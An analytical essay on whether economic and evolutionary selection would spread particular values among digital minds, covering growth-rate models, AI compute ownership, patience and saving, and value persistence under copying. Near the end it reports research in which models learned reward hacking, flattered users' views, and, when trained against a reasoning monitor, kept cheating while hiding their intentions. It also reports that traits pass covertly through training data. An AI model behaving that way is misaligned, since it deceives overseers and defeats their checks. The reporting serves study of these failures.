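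The difference between two groups' growth rates determines how fast their shares of the population change, so Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, warns biologists against measuring selection by the ratio of the rates. Growth of 2% against 1% changes shares exactly as fast as growth of 51% against 50%, although the ratio is 2 in the first case and barely above 1 in the second. Speeding up a whole economy still speeds up selection, because it also widens the difference. If rates of 10% and 8% rose to 100% and 80%, the difference would grow from 2 points to 20, and the faster-growing group would go from 1% to 50% of the population in 23 years instead of 230.

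### Why wealth alone does not compound

If two groups grow at the same rate, their relative sizes stay the same, however unequal their wealth and however fast they grow. Suppose one owner has 90 units of compute, another has 10, and both grow tenfold. The richer owner's lead grows from 80 units to 800, but its share stays at 90%.

Unequal wealth can still cause one large shift in the population's values when digital minds first become common. Suppose 1% of people share a distinctive set of values and own 30% of all compute. If all owners use their compute to run minds that share their values, and each mind uses the same amount of compute, the share of minds with the distinctive values will rise from 1% towards 30% as digital minds come to outnumber humans, then level off. In the owner version of the selection argument, unequal wealth is therefore enough for a single shift, but continuing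 change requires unequal growth.

An owner whose compute keeps growing faster can catch up even from a very unequal start. If the copying owner in the earlier example starts with a tenth of all compute, and its compute grows five percentage points a year faster than the telescope owner's, the two will have equal compute after ln 9 / 0.05, or about 44 years.

A temporary growth advantage has a permanent but limited effect on a group's share of the population. If a group starts at 1% of the population, grows ten percentage points a year faster than the rest for ten years, and then grows at the same rate as everyone else, its share rises to about 2.7% and stays there.

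Real growth rates also go up and down, and the simple average can mislead. A lineage that grows by 50% one year and shrinks by 40% the next averages 5% growth a year, but it loses a tenth of its size every two years. The right measure is the average of the logarithm of growth, which Lo and Zhao use, in keeping with Hanson's suggestion about logarithmic values. They think this measure matters especially for AI, since copies that share software and infrastructure can all fail at once.

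Simulations show how much the speed of selection depends on the gap between growth rates. In the model, each AI lineage divides its activity between helping humans and growing itself. Helping uses resources, but it can benefit a lineage if humans restore helpful systems first after a failure. Each generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts between three months and a year. If humans give no preference to helpful systems and helping reduces growth by 5% per cycle, a fully helpful lineage shrinks by about 92% relative to a fully selfish one within 50 cycles, or about 25 years if each cycle lasts six months.

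When Lo and Zhao started from 101 types, each helping slightly more often than the last, and let humans reward helpfulness, the change was far slower. In three cases, the median time for the population to come close to its long-run mix was between 600 and 2,200 cycles, or 300 to 1,100 years at two cycles a year. Types that help almost equally often grow at almost the same rate, so selection changes their relative shares slowly. The parameters are illustrative, so these results are not forecasts, but they show that short generations alone don't make selection fast.

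### When some new minds defect

So far every new mind has kept its group's values. Suppose instead that a fraction *m* of the group's new minds turn out to hold the values of the rest, for whatever reason. The group still produces new minds at the rate *g*₁, but its own numbers grow only at (1 − *m*)*g*₁, and the rest gains the defectors. The replicator equation then becomes

d*x*/d*t* = *x*[(1 − *x*)(*g*₁ − *g*₂) − *mg*₁].

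The first term in the brackets is the gain from growing faster, which shrinks as the group gets larger and has fewer others to outgrow. The second is the loss from defection, which does not shrink. The share stops changing when the two terms are equal, at

*x* = 1 − *mg*₁/(*g*₁ − *g*₂),

provided that this is positive. With growth of 10% against 8% and a tenth of new minds defecting, the share settles at 50%. If a twentieth defect, it settles at 75%. If a fifth or more defect, the group's loyal members grow no faster than the rest and the group dwindles away.

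Defection also slows the approach to this ceiling. Starting at 1%, the group in the example needs about 390 years to reach 25%, compared with 175 years if nobody defected. A small lead in growth therefore takes a long time to have much effect, and modest defection can cancel it. But if the growth rates were 100% and 8%, the ceiling would be 89% of the population, even with the same tenth defecting.

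The formula comes from a standard model of mutation. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) describes two types of virus in which the faster one keeps producing mutants of the slower type. As the mutation rate rises, the faster type's share of the population gradually falls. Past a certain rate, which biologists call the error threshold, the faster type disappears even though it still produces more offspring. If some of the slower type's offspring mutate back into the faster type, the faster type never disappears entirely.

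The version in which some new minds defect assumes that existing minds stay as they are. If operators often replace old minds with newer versions, this may overstate how much defection the group can survive. Suppose every mind is replaced each year, so that a group growing by 10% produces 1.10 new minds for each old one. The same formula applies, with 1.10 and 1.08 in place of 10% and 8%, and the group disappears if more than about 1.8% of new minds defect. Fast replacement therefore requires new minds to keep the group's values much more reliably, unless the replacements are exact copies.

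This example also assumes that defectors grow at the slower rate, which makes sense if the group grows quickly because of its values. But a lineage might grow quickly because it has better engineers or cheaper electricity, and defectors could keep those advantages. Loyal members would then grow at 9% and defectors within the same lineage at 10%. The lineage would take over the population, but a shrinking share of its members would hold its original values.

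Designed AIs may also have descendants that have little in common with them. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their successors while humans decide how much compute each successor gets. Harris shows that one family of designs takes over if its long-run growth, averaged over all its descendants, exceeds that of everything else. A design that gets plenty of compute now can still lose if its successors do badly. A creator comparing growth rates would therefore need to know how fast the whole line of descent grows, and the first generation's growth may predict that poorly.

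### Crawford's simulations

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, applied the replicator equation to values. He was responding to the AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that natural selection favors patience, so people who care about the distant future will eventually have the most influence over it. Christiano also thought that these people's values were only modestly worse than his own. Crawford calls people who care about the distant future and roughly share Christiano's values "aligned longtermists", and those who do not care about it "shorttermists". In his model, a group can grow by conversion as well as by the arrival of new members.

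In the first simulation, aligned longtermists start at 1% of the population and grow 10 percentage points a year faster than shorttermists. Crawford states that they reach 5% within seven years, but this does not fit his equation. The ratio of longtermists to shorttermists has to rise from 1:99 to 1:19, a factor of 5.2, which takes 16.5 years if growth is continuous and a little over 17 if it comes in yearly steps. After seven years, longtermists would make up only about 2% of the population. To reach 5% by then, they would have to grow about 24 points a year faster than shorttermists.

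Crawford's figures for a 50% advantage, about 10% of the population after five years and 60% after ten, fit the equation only if "50% higher" means a difference of 50 percentage points in a continuous rate. But he describes the group's growth factor as 50% higher at each step, which would give it a 37% share after ten steps. The seven-year figure also appears to be a mistake. Neither problem affects his main argument, which depends on which group wins and not on when it does.

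Christiano then adds a group of fanatics, who care about the distant future but want something he would find terrible. They start at 0.2% of the population with a growth rate of 1.8 per step, while aligned longtermists start at 1% with a rate of 1.5 and everyone else grows at a rate of 1. At first, both minorities increase their share of the population. According to the equation, the fanatics catch up with the aligned longtermists after about 5.4 steps, when each group has about 11% of the population. The aligned longtermists' share keeps rising for another three steps and peaks at just over 20%. By then the fanatics make up half the population and the average growth rate has reached 1.5, so the aligned longtermists' share starts to fall. After 20 steps it is back to about 1%, although their absolute numbers grow throughout.

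A group can grow faster than most of the population for years and still end up as a tiny share of it if a rival group grows even faster. Growing faster than a slow majority is therefore weak evidence that a group's values will last.

In another simulation, the aligned longtermists come to dominate the population even though they are never the fastest-growing group. They start at 5% and grow at a steady rate of 1.5. Ten fanatical groups start at 9.5% each and take turns growing quickly. At each step, one grows at a rate of 2 and the other nine at 0.8, so each averages 0.92 over a full round. After ten steps, the equation gives the aligned longtermists about 95% of the population.

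Crawford thinks it rather implausible that any fanatical group would stay ahead forever, and equally implausible that aligned longtermists would stay ahead of every such group. He notes that fanatical movements have often spread fastest in times of fear and crisis, and concludes that nobody can estimate the relevant rates well enough to be confident about the outcome. That conclusion is reasonable for human movements, whose growth depends on persuasion and changes with the times. Digital minds that keep their creators' values when copied might grow at steadier rates, but only while the conditions that gave them their lead lasted.

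Crawford also offers a proof that if one of two groups always grows faster than the other, its share of the population approaches 100%. The proof needs the extra assumption that the difference in growth rates does not shrink towards zero, and several ordinary processes could make it shrink.

### What ends the exponential phase

Selection can continue even when the amount of compute is fixed. Suppose nobody can build more hardware, and owners rent the existing hardware to the highest bidder. A lineage that can pay more gains the compute that others lose. Average growth is zero, but the difference between the groups' growth rates can be as large as before. Harris notes that in the standard biological model, resource limits change the size of the population without affecting the share of each type. This holds when scarcity lowers every group's growth rate by the same number of percentage points.

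Scarcity could instead shrink all growth rates in proportion, until all groups stop growing at the same time. Chevin describes a case like this, in which two types share the same maximum population and the faster type's advantage fades to zero as they approach it. The faster group's final share then depends on how much room for growth is left, not on how many years pass. Suppose one group would grow at 10% and the rest at 8% if compute were plentiful, and both rates fall in proportion as it runs out. If the rest grows a thousandfold before growth stops, the faster group grows about 5,600-fold. If it started with 1% of the population, it finishes with 5.4%. It would finish with half only if the rest grew almost a hundred-million-fold.

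In this situation, the replicator equation no longer works on its own. *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”* (Tarnita and Traulsen, 2025) shows that when a population's size is limited and its groups have different underlying growth rates, calculating each group's share generally requires tracking total numbers too. A forecast for digital minds would need estimates of both the growth rates and how much compute people will eventually build.

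Secure ownership can stop resource shares from changing. Once owners have claimed all available compute, a lineage can expand only if someone sells or rents hardware to it, or if it takes hardware by force or law. The telescope owner then keeps its share for as long as its property rights hold and it sells no processors. Before that point, it may lose most of its share while there is still new compute to buy, but it keeps its majority if the expansion ends early. Headcount shares could still change if some owners switched to smaller minds.

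A group's advantage may also shrink as the group grows. For example, a lineage of excellent contract lawyers earns less per copy once it has filled most of the legal jobs. Suppose a group's lead in growth rate starts at ten percentage points and shrinks in proportion to the rest of the population's share. The group then grows from 1% to 50% of the population in 56 years, compared with 46 if its lead stayed constant. But reaching 99% takes nearly 1,100 years instead of 92, so minorities survive for a very long time.

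If the group's lead in growth rate falls to zero before the group has taken over, the population settles into a permanent mix. In a well-known example retold by Tarnita and Traulsen, aggressive animals ("hawks") and peaceful ones ("doves") compete for a prize. A hawk takes the whole prize from a dove, but two hawks fight and risk serious injury. Hawks therefore do well when rare and badly when common. If an injury does four times as much harm as the prize does good, the population settles at one quarter hawks. Values that spread by exploiting more cooperative minds could also stop short of taking over, whereas values that lead their holders to save more might not.

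Imitation also reduces differences in growth. Suppose a group starts at 1% of the population and grows ten percentage points a year faster than its rivals, but they copy its methods, so this lead halves every five years. The group always grows faster than the rest, yet its share levels off at about 2%. Its values remain rare even though its methods have spread to everyone.

If rivals copy the values along with the methods, imitation speeds up value drift instead. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated 512 users of AI assistants. Less successful users tended to copy the model and instructions of more successful ones, so successful approaches could spread without anyone creating a new mind. But copying was imperfect and some users changed their approach at random, so the population never became uniform and kept fluctuating around a mix of approaches.

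## Whether large compute owners would stay ahead

A few companies own most of the world's AI hardware, so under the owner version of the selection argument, their values should spread. This depends on whether their holdings grow at least as fast as everyone else's, and on who inside each company decides how to use the hardware.

### Who owns the hardware now

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle own more than 70% of the world's AI compute. Google alone has about a quarter, equivalent to around 5 million of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. Chinese companies together own just over 5%. That figure leaves out smuggled chips, but Epoch AI doubts that smuggling closes much of the gap.

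The five American companies' combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The odds formula implies that their holdings grew about 21 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. If that difference in growth lasted, they would own 90% of the total in a little over six years, but less than two years of data from an investment boom can't support such a forecast.

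Large compute owners gained their share by buying heavily, and they would lose it quickly if they stopped. Emberson estimates that world capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, if Google stopped buying chips, its share would fall from 25% to under 8% in one year and about 2% in two. The expansion may be slowing, since Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Even if total capacity grew only that fast, Google's share would fall to 4% after two years without new chips.

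Chip owners often do not create the minds that run on their hardware. They rent it to labs, which decide what their own models are like. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent most of what they use from cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google's own AI lab 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. According to a separate Epoch AI analysis, OpenAI accounts for 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute, and the five best-resourced developers together probably account for less than half.

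This division may not last. Klein (2026) reports in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that the labs are becoming operators of huge data centers themselves. Siegler (2026) points out in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* that the big technology companies also hold large but non-controlling stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Whose values an owner has

"Google's values" could mean the values of several groups. Most shareholders may agree on little except that they want a good return. Most of the stock also belongs to a small part of the public. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) reports that the richest 1% of American households own 54% of the publicly traded stock that households hold, and the poorest half own 1%.

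Founders can have far more control over a company than their wealth suggests. *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder resolution on the website of the investor network PRI, states that Mark Zuckerberg has 61% of the votes at Meta but owns only about 13% of the company. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control 52.7% of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company.

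Founders and shareholders may disagree about how much to reinvest. In October 2026, Parekh wrote in *'The Gang's All Here' in AI. Amazon, SpaceXSI & Nvidia. ARD #196* that Google had lost about half a trillion dollars of market value because of its spending, while investors rewarded Microsoft for spending less freely. Shareholders who want their money sooner can sell Alphabet's stock, but they can't outvote its founders. So the growth of Alphabet's quarter of the world's AI compute could depend on how long two or three people are willing to wait for returns.

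Large compute owners could also lose control of their hardware to lenders, investors or governments. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that companies sometimes own data centers jointly with outside investors or pledge them as security for loans, so if an investment failed, the hardware could pass to people who never meant to create digital minds. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Either government could tax the chips on its territory, restrict their use or seize them without already owning them.

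### What makes a share grow

An owner's growth rate, *g*, depends mainly on three quantities:

*g* = *sr* − *l*.

Here *r* is the yearly return on the owner's wealth after electricity, upkeep and wear, and *s* is the fraction of that return the owner reinvests. The fraction of wealth the owner loses each year to wealth taxes, gifts, confiscation and heirs who use it for other purposes is *l*.

Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that chips depreciate by 30% a year, so hardware that earns half its purchase price in a year returns only 20% after depreciation. An owner who spent all the earnings and replaced nothing would have hardware worth about a sixth of its original value after five years.

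Suppose one owner has 90 units of compute, another has 10, and both earn 20% a year on their holdings after accounting for wear. The large owner reinvests a quarter of its income and spends the rest, so it grows by 5% a year. The small owner reinvests 95% and grows by 19%. After 18 years, the large owner has more than doubled its holdings to about 217 units, but the small owner has about 229.

A large owner can avoid this if its size brings better returns. If it earned a 30% return because it designed its own chips or bought them at a discount, it could match the small owner's growth by reinvesting 63% of its income and spend the rest however it liked.

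Owners can also reinvest more than they earn by borrowing or selling shares. Parekh, citing CNBC, reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after investment, was minus $42.4 billion. Outside money lets newcomers catch up quickly with much richer companies. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and is now spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year. But a founder who doubles a company's compute by selling half the company owns no more compute than before. The company's share of the world total may rise while the founder's does not, unless the founder keeps voting control.

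Losses change owners' shares of wealth only if some owners lose a larger fraction than others. A tax that takes the same fraction of everyone's wealth leaves shares unchanged, while a progressive tax slows the largest owners. Inheritance affects owners unequally, depending on their heirs. If a fortune is split between two heirs every 30 years and one of them always has different values, heirs with the original values receive only half the fortune each generation. This is equivalent to reducing annual growth by about 2.3 percentage points, enough to cancel a modest advantage in saving. New managers can have the same effect at a company. An owner with a 1% chance each year of losing everything has about a 37% chance of lasting a century.

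### The argument that selection favors patience

In 2013 Christiano argued that patient people will eventually have the most influence, because people who care what the world will be like in a thousand years have more reason to save than people who care mainly about their own comfort. He expected the same in politics, where people who care about distant outcomes would use their power to shape later institutions rather than to win today's disputes. Their specific goals for the future hardly affect this strategy, since someone who hopes to fill the universe with happy people and someone who hopes to fill it with copies of himself should both start by acquiring resources.

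History does not look much like this, which Christiano attributed to people being poor at planning backwards from distant goals and unable to pass on their values reliably. To last, a foundation has to hire new staff, whose opinions gradually pull it back towards those of the general pool of applicants. He thought machine intelligence could remove both obstacles, because each generation might then choose the values of the next directly. Crawford quotes his view that the rise of patience is "one of the most solid features of an uncertain future".

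Economists have proved related results, though under conditions that real compute owners may not meet. The economist Robert Becker, in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium with Heterogeneous Households* (1980), modeled households that differ only in patience. Each has a discount factor *β*, the weight it gives to next year's satisfaction relative to this year's. If capital earns a return *r*, a household is content to keep its wealth constant only when

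*β*(1 + *r*) = 1.

More patient households save and less patient ones run down their savings. As capital accumulates, its return falls, until only the most patient households still think it worth holding. In the long run they own all the capital and everyone else lives on wages.

In Becker's model, households live forever, or care about their descendants as much as about themselves. Their patience never changes, and they can't borrow against future wages. The model leaves out confiscation of wealth and differences in returns between households. The theorem describes the economy's eventual steady state but not how long it would take to reach it.

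Once the future is uncertain, patience can fail to save a trader with bad judgment. Alvaro Sandroni, in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), and Lawrence Blume and David Easley, in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), studied which traders keep a share of wealth in the long run. In the simplest case, each trader has a survival index,

ln *β* − *D*,

where *D* measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the true probabilities, and is zero if they are correct. A trader with a lower index than somebody else eventually holds almost nothing.

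For example, suppose a fair coin toss decides each year's fortunes. One trader knows the coin is fair and has a discount factor of 0.97. A second is more patient, with a discount factor of 0.98, but thinks heads comes up 60% of the time. Their indexes are about −0.030 and −0.041, so the second trader is gradually ruined. If the second trader put the chance of heads at 55%, their index would be about −0.025, and the first trader would be gradually ruined instead.

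In this result, a trader's attitude to risk doesn't affect survival, but only if traders can insure against every possible event and the economy's total resources stay between fixed limits. Blume and Easley showed that without full insurance, traders with mistaken beliefs can outlast those with correct ones, for instance because their mistakes lead them to save more.

The condition about fixed limits fails badly for compute, which more than triples every year. In a growing economy, an owner's spending also depends on how much the owner dislikes uneven consumption. Economists write the planned growth rate of consumption as

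(*r* − *ρ*)/*γ*,

where *ρ* is the yearly rate at which the owner discounts the future and *γ* measures the preference for even consumption. Wealth grows at the same rate if returns are steady and the owner has no other income. Suppose capital earns 10%. An owner with *ρ* = 1% and *γ* = 3 plans to grow by 3% a year, and a less patient owner with *ρ* = 3% and *γ* = 1 plans to grow by 7%. The patient owner falls behind because an owner who expects to be much richer later, and dislikes living modestly until then, spends some of the gains early. So selection in a booming economy favors people who are willing to save, which is not quite the same as favoring people who care about the future.

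Selection for patience could also be slow even when the economy grows quickly. An owner with *γ* = 1 spends a fraction *ρ* of their wealth each year, so if two such owners discount at 1% and 5%, their growth rates differ by four percentage points whether capital earns 10% or 200%. With that difference, the patient group needs about 115 years to go from 1% of wealth to half. By contrast, the large and small owners in the earlier example spent fixed fractions of their income, so higher returns would have widened the gap between them.

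A digital mind that thinks a hundred times faster than a human would experience about a hundred years in each calendar year. If it discounted the future by 5% for each year it experienced, it would spend its wealth within months unless it changed its habits, while slower owners kept theirs.

### What happens when capital no longer needs workers

So far, there has been a limit to how far patient savers can get ahead, because machines need people to use them. Trammell and Patel give the example of hammers, which lose value when there aren't enough hands to hold them. As savers accumulate capital, its return falls and wages rise, so other people benefit from their saving. The economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate indefinitely unless wars or other shocks interrupt it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past because returns fall in this way. They cite a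 review of 77 studies that found capital to be a poor substitute for labor in the United States.

They think he will be right once machines can substitute well for every kind of human work. Additional machines would then remain useful no matter how many there were, and nearly all income would go to their owners. Inequality would still level off if everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same fraction, earned the same return and suffered no shocks, but it might level off at a Gini coefficient of 0.95, on a scale where 0 means equal incomes and 1 means one person gets everything. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

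Trammell and Patel doubt that rich and poor would save equally or earn equal returns. The rich have historically saved more, and large investors can buy into private companies that are closed to small ones. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Founders of new companies now sometimes overtake old fortunes, but that would stop if the entrepreneurs were AI systems owned by existing investors. An heir who squandered a fortune could never earn it back, because even high wages would be tiny compared with the income from large fortunes. Trammell and Patel therefore expect rich families to rely more on trusts, or on AI systems that can commit to a savings plan, to stop their descendants from overspending.

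How much risk owners take matters as well as how much they save. Suppose an owner can bet repeatedly on ventures that double the stake 60% of the time and lose it otherwise. Betting 20% of total wealth each time gives typical growth of about 2% a round. Betting half raises the average outcome but makes typical wealth shrink by about 3% a round, because the wins usually don't make up for the losses. Betting only 5% gives growth of less than 1%. The Kelly rule, a formula for the bet size that maximizes typical growth, gives 20% in this case. Trammell and Patel report that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who invest roughly by this rule will almost certainly end up with nearly everything. They add that a poorer investor may be able to catch up only by taking bigger risks, and would probably go bust trying.

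If they are right, initial wealth predicts a large share later only because larger investors have access to better investments. With equal access, a thriftier rival can overcome a richer owner's head start, as in the example of the two owners. Size could even become a disadvantage if large investors ran out of good investments. The advantage of size is therefore the part of their forecast that matters most for the owner version, and they admit that better financial technology could shrink that advantage by pooling small savings.

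Their main remedy is a progressive tax on capital, which they think would have to be global. Investors can already avoid a tax by putting new money in other countries. If capital earns 5% a year, a country without the tax takes about a decade to accumulate twice as much capital as a taxed country that started with the same amount. If capital earns 100% a year, this takes one year.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, focused on two of their claims, that labor's share of income will fall to zero and that a capital tax is almost the only remedy. He found it hard to keep track of the separate questions behind them, including how fast equipment wears out. The rate of wear strongly affects owners' returns. If machines earn 40% of their price each year and wear out at 30%, the owner gains 10%. If competition reduces their earnings by an eighth, to 35%, the gain falls by half. A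 small drop in demand for compute could therefore greatly slow the growth of its owners' wealth.

Trammell has since questioned the assumption that machines will replace all human work. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* discusses "human-intrinsic" goods, such as a concert that people attend partly because the performers are human. If the rich spent much of their income on such goods, wages could remain a large part of the economy. That would let people without capital save more, but it would not by itself redistribute compute, because they would still have to buy it.

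Other critics doubt that property rights would survive such a change. According to Slashdot's summary, Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, thinks it is contradictory to imagine both AI that can do everything and stable property law. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, lists assumptions that he thinks are unlikely to hold, including the unstated one that the world would continue to support humans at all. These objections do not affect Trammell and Patel's reasoning about saving. But their forecast covers generations, and a single successful confiscation in that time could outweigh any difference in how much people save. Compute owners also depend on governments for power, land and protection, so the law seems unlikely to keep favoring them once most voters receive only a tiny share of all income, unless the owners also control the government.

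### Whether patient people would have more influence

Crawford accepts Christiano's argument for part of his paper and then argues against it. He treats a group's influence as the number of its members multiplied by their average influence, so a large or rich group could still have little effect on the future.

One of Crawford's reasons is that people who care about the distant future may be unusually reluctant to take drastic action. They give more weight to very large harms, they know how badly their plans might turn out, and they worry that their moral views could be mistaken. Someone with short-term aims may have fewer scruples. Crawford gives the example of Donald Trump, who he thinks probably cares mostly about the near term, but whose decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement could have had large long-term effects.

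This is a good objection to Christiano's claim about influence but a weaker one to his claim about wealth. Saving is one of the least drastic things an owner can do, and an owner who is unsure what to value has good reason to save and decide later. But saving quickly might require taking part in something dangerous. An owner who thinks the race to build more powerful AI is reckless might refuse to invest in it and fall behind owners who don't share that worry. Owners focused on the short term could also do lasting damage to patient ones by starting a war or changing the property laws that old fortunes depend on.

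The fanatics Crawford describes are patient too, and he thinks they may be more willing to seize power or silence opponents. But he also thinks people who share Christiano's values may reason better and cooperate more easily, and he does not claim to know which side would win. We can therefore infer little from selection for patience about what patient people will eventually do with their wealth. A religious order, a family trust and a philanthropist could all save 95% of their income and share no other values.

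### Growing rich without creating minds

Saving increases an owner's share of resources, but not necessarily the number of minds that hold the owner's values. Suppose a patient owner has 60% of all wealth and keeps it in land, factories and chips that other people rent. Another group has the remaining 40% and runs a million minds that share its values. The patient owner may soon have 80% of the wealth while still having no digital minds that share its values. The big cloud companies are partly in this position, since they grow richer by renting chips to OpenAI and Anthropic, which use them to run models they designed themselves.

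Creating a mind counts as saving if the mind's work earns more than its hardware costs, and patient owners will create as many such minds as they can find work for. Creating a mind for company, or out of a wish for more minds like oneself, is consumption if the mind never repays its cost. Selection for wealth works against creating minds that don't repay their cost, as Hanson argued about lineages that copy themselves for the sake of copying. But an owner who creates only profitable minds will choose whatever values make those minds good workers, and these may not be the owner's own values.

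A patient owner may also have a reason to delay creating minds. The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year, so money set aside for a year could buy about 13 times as many minds of the same ability. An owner who wants as many minds as possible in the distant future would do better to put off creating those that earn nothing. In the meantime, less patient creators would have a larger share of the population than of the wealth. Their lead in numbers might disappear once the patient owners began to spend, though it might last if the existing minds had votes and used them to change the rules first.

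Trammell and Patel describe how policy could reverse the advantage of saving. If governments permanently capped the gap between the highest incomes and the median, extra saving would stop bringing in extra income, and people with high birth rates would make up a growing share of the population. This shift could happen much faster with digital minds. If each new mind received an equal share of income from taxes on capital, creating minds could be a better way to gain resources than buying chips.

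## Whether created minds keep their creators' values

Money spent on new minds spreads the spender's values only if the minds acquire those values and keep them. The growth-rate calculations summarized this with a single number, the fraction of new minds that defect. In practice, that fraction depends on how the creator makes the minds, what happens to them afterwards, and who else can change them. There is little evidence on this, because experiments on today's AI systems mostly measure a small preference or a single habit, which may not behave like a moral conviction.

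### Lossy copies and exact copies

Christiano called human descendants "very lossy copies", a term from computing for copies that lose detail, as compressed photographs do. Children get genes and an upbringing from their parents, but they also learn from friends, teachers and the times they live in. Christiano noted that even parents who value freedom of choice would like their children to value it too, and cannot be sure that they will. A foundation's new staff are lossy copies in the same sense. Natural selection can act only on what passes reliably from one generation to the next, so it has had little effect on values.

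A software copy, by contrast, keeps even the original's doubts and half-finished arguments. But not every new digital mind is an exact copy, and the more often minds are replaced, the more reliably each generation must pass on its values for them to last. If a tenth of each human generation drops a family's convictions, and a generation lasts 30 years, half of the descendants still hold those convictions after about 200 years. If a digital lineage loses only one mind in a thousand per generation but replaces all its minds every three months, half of its minds still hold the original convictions after about 170 years. The convictions fade slightly faster in the digital lineage, even though the loss per generation is a hundred times smaller.

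### What happens after copying

An exact copy of an emulation starts out identical to the original, but Hanson expected the two to diverge as their experiences did. He thought some families of copies might be very loyal while others fought constantly. After a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience, an emulation might also go mad in some way that nobody has seen before, or gradually lose the ability to learn. Hanson describes an emulation that runs about 260 times as fast as a human brain, so it would have 300 years of experience in 14 months.

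An owner can prevent most of this drift by regularly replacing copies with the saved original, as a superorganism would. Shulman imagined a government using this method to staff an army, a police force and a bureaucracy whose members never changed their politics, perhaps with one copy for every resident. Two rival countries could also use joint teams of copies to inspect each other's territory. Regularly returning the inspectors to their saved state would erase any secrets they had learned.

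Suppose a copy has a 1% chance of abandoning a particular conviction in each year of experience. If the copies run for 50 years of their own time, about 40% of them will have abandoned it. If the owner replaces every copy each month with a fresh copy of the original, fewer than one in a thousand will have abandoned it at any moment.

This also erases what the copies have learned, so an owner who wants skilled workers will sometimes make an experienced copy the new template. Any change in that copy's values then spreads to all the others. If the owner promotes a copy with one more year of experience each year, the conviction has about a 60% chance of surviving 50 promotions. On average, this preserves the conviction no better than letting the copies run. But the copies all keep the conviction or all lose it, whereas copies left running become a mixture of loyal and disloyal minds. The owner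 can improve the odds by testing each candidate before promoting it, as Shulman suggested.

In his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests that Shulman's plan makes most sense if a mind's values are like a small file, easy to store and copy. He questions that assumption because values may be hard to separate from everything else the mind knows. When parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may shift along with their skills, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources.

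Competition could also push owners to alter emulations in risky ways. Shulman expects this if an alteration raises productivity but might cause insanity or change the emulation's values, since rivals who adopted it could outbid anyone who refused.

### Whose values direct the work

An owner may not need the workers to share the owner's convictions. Carlsmith distinguishes between labor, the values that direct it, and what those values are about. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labor, the parents' concern directs it, and the children are what the parents value. Today the distinction often makes little difference, because many people work to look after themselves. In an economy of digital minds, AI systems might do all the work on behalf of humans, who would spend the proceeds on something else.

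Suppose a utilitarian owner runs 10,000 digital workers who want only to do their jobs well. The owner spends the profits on 50,000 other digital minds, which live pleasantly and care mostly about music. About five in six of all these minds then care mostly about music and only the owner is a utilitarian, but the owner still decides, on utilitarian grounds, how all the compute is used.

The workers' own values start to matter once they have some control over resources. This could happen if a law gives them votes or wages, if the owner dies without heirs, or if the owner is too slow to check what fast workers do between instructions. Workers with no aims beyond obedience will serve whoever takes over, so an owner who has enormous influence through them can lose all of it in a single change of ownership. Workers who shared the owner's convictions might go on acting on those convictions.

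Some values may also be harder than others to give to a machine. Carlsmith uses the term "alignment tax" for the extra disadvantage an owner faces from having to direct AI at a particular goal. He notes that clicks are easy to count, while people have often thought goodness hard to measure. If so, some lineages would keep their creators' values more reliably than others, and selection would favor them for it. Suppose two owners start with equally many minds and each adds new ones at 10% a year. One wants clicks and loses 1% of the new minds to other values, while the other wants something harder to specify and loses 10%. After a century, the first owner has about 71% of the minds still loyal to either of them.

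### Who shapes a designed mind

The firm that trains an AI system gets the first chance to shape its values, but it usually wants a product that sells. A customer then rents the system and gives it instructions. In Carlsmith's terms, the customer's values direct its labor, within whatever limits the firm trained into it.

A customer's influence usually ends with the session, because the next customer starts from the same trained file. Customers affect later generations only if the firm trains on their conversations or lets them retrain their own versions. Renting a mind therefore gives a customer temporary control over resources, while the firm keeps most of the control over what later models inherit.

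Training can also produce dispositions that neither the firm nor the customer wanted. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reviews earlier research on this. Firms train models to produce work that human evaluators prefer, and as a result the models tend to agree with whatever views a user expresses. Models that are rewarded for passing automated checks sometimes learn to cheat on them, which is called reward hacking. Baker and colleagues (2025) added to the training reward a monitor that read each model's reasoning and looked for cheating. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid their intentions. A creator who trains against signs of disloyalty may therefore end up with minds that are just as disloyal but harder to test.

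### Traits that pass through training data

A model can also pick up a trait from text that never mentions it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with, for example, cats, and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers sometimes named the cat as its favorite animal. The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but much less consistent in models that anyone can download.

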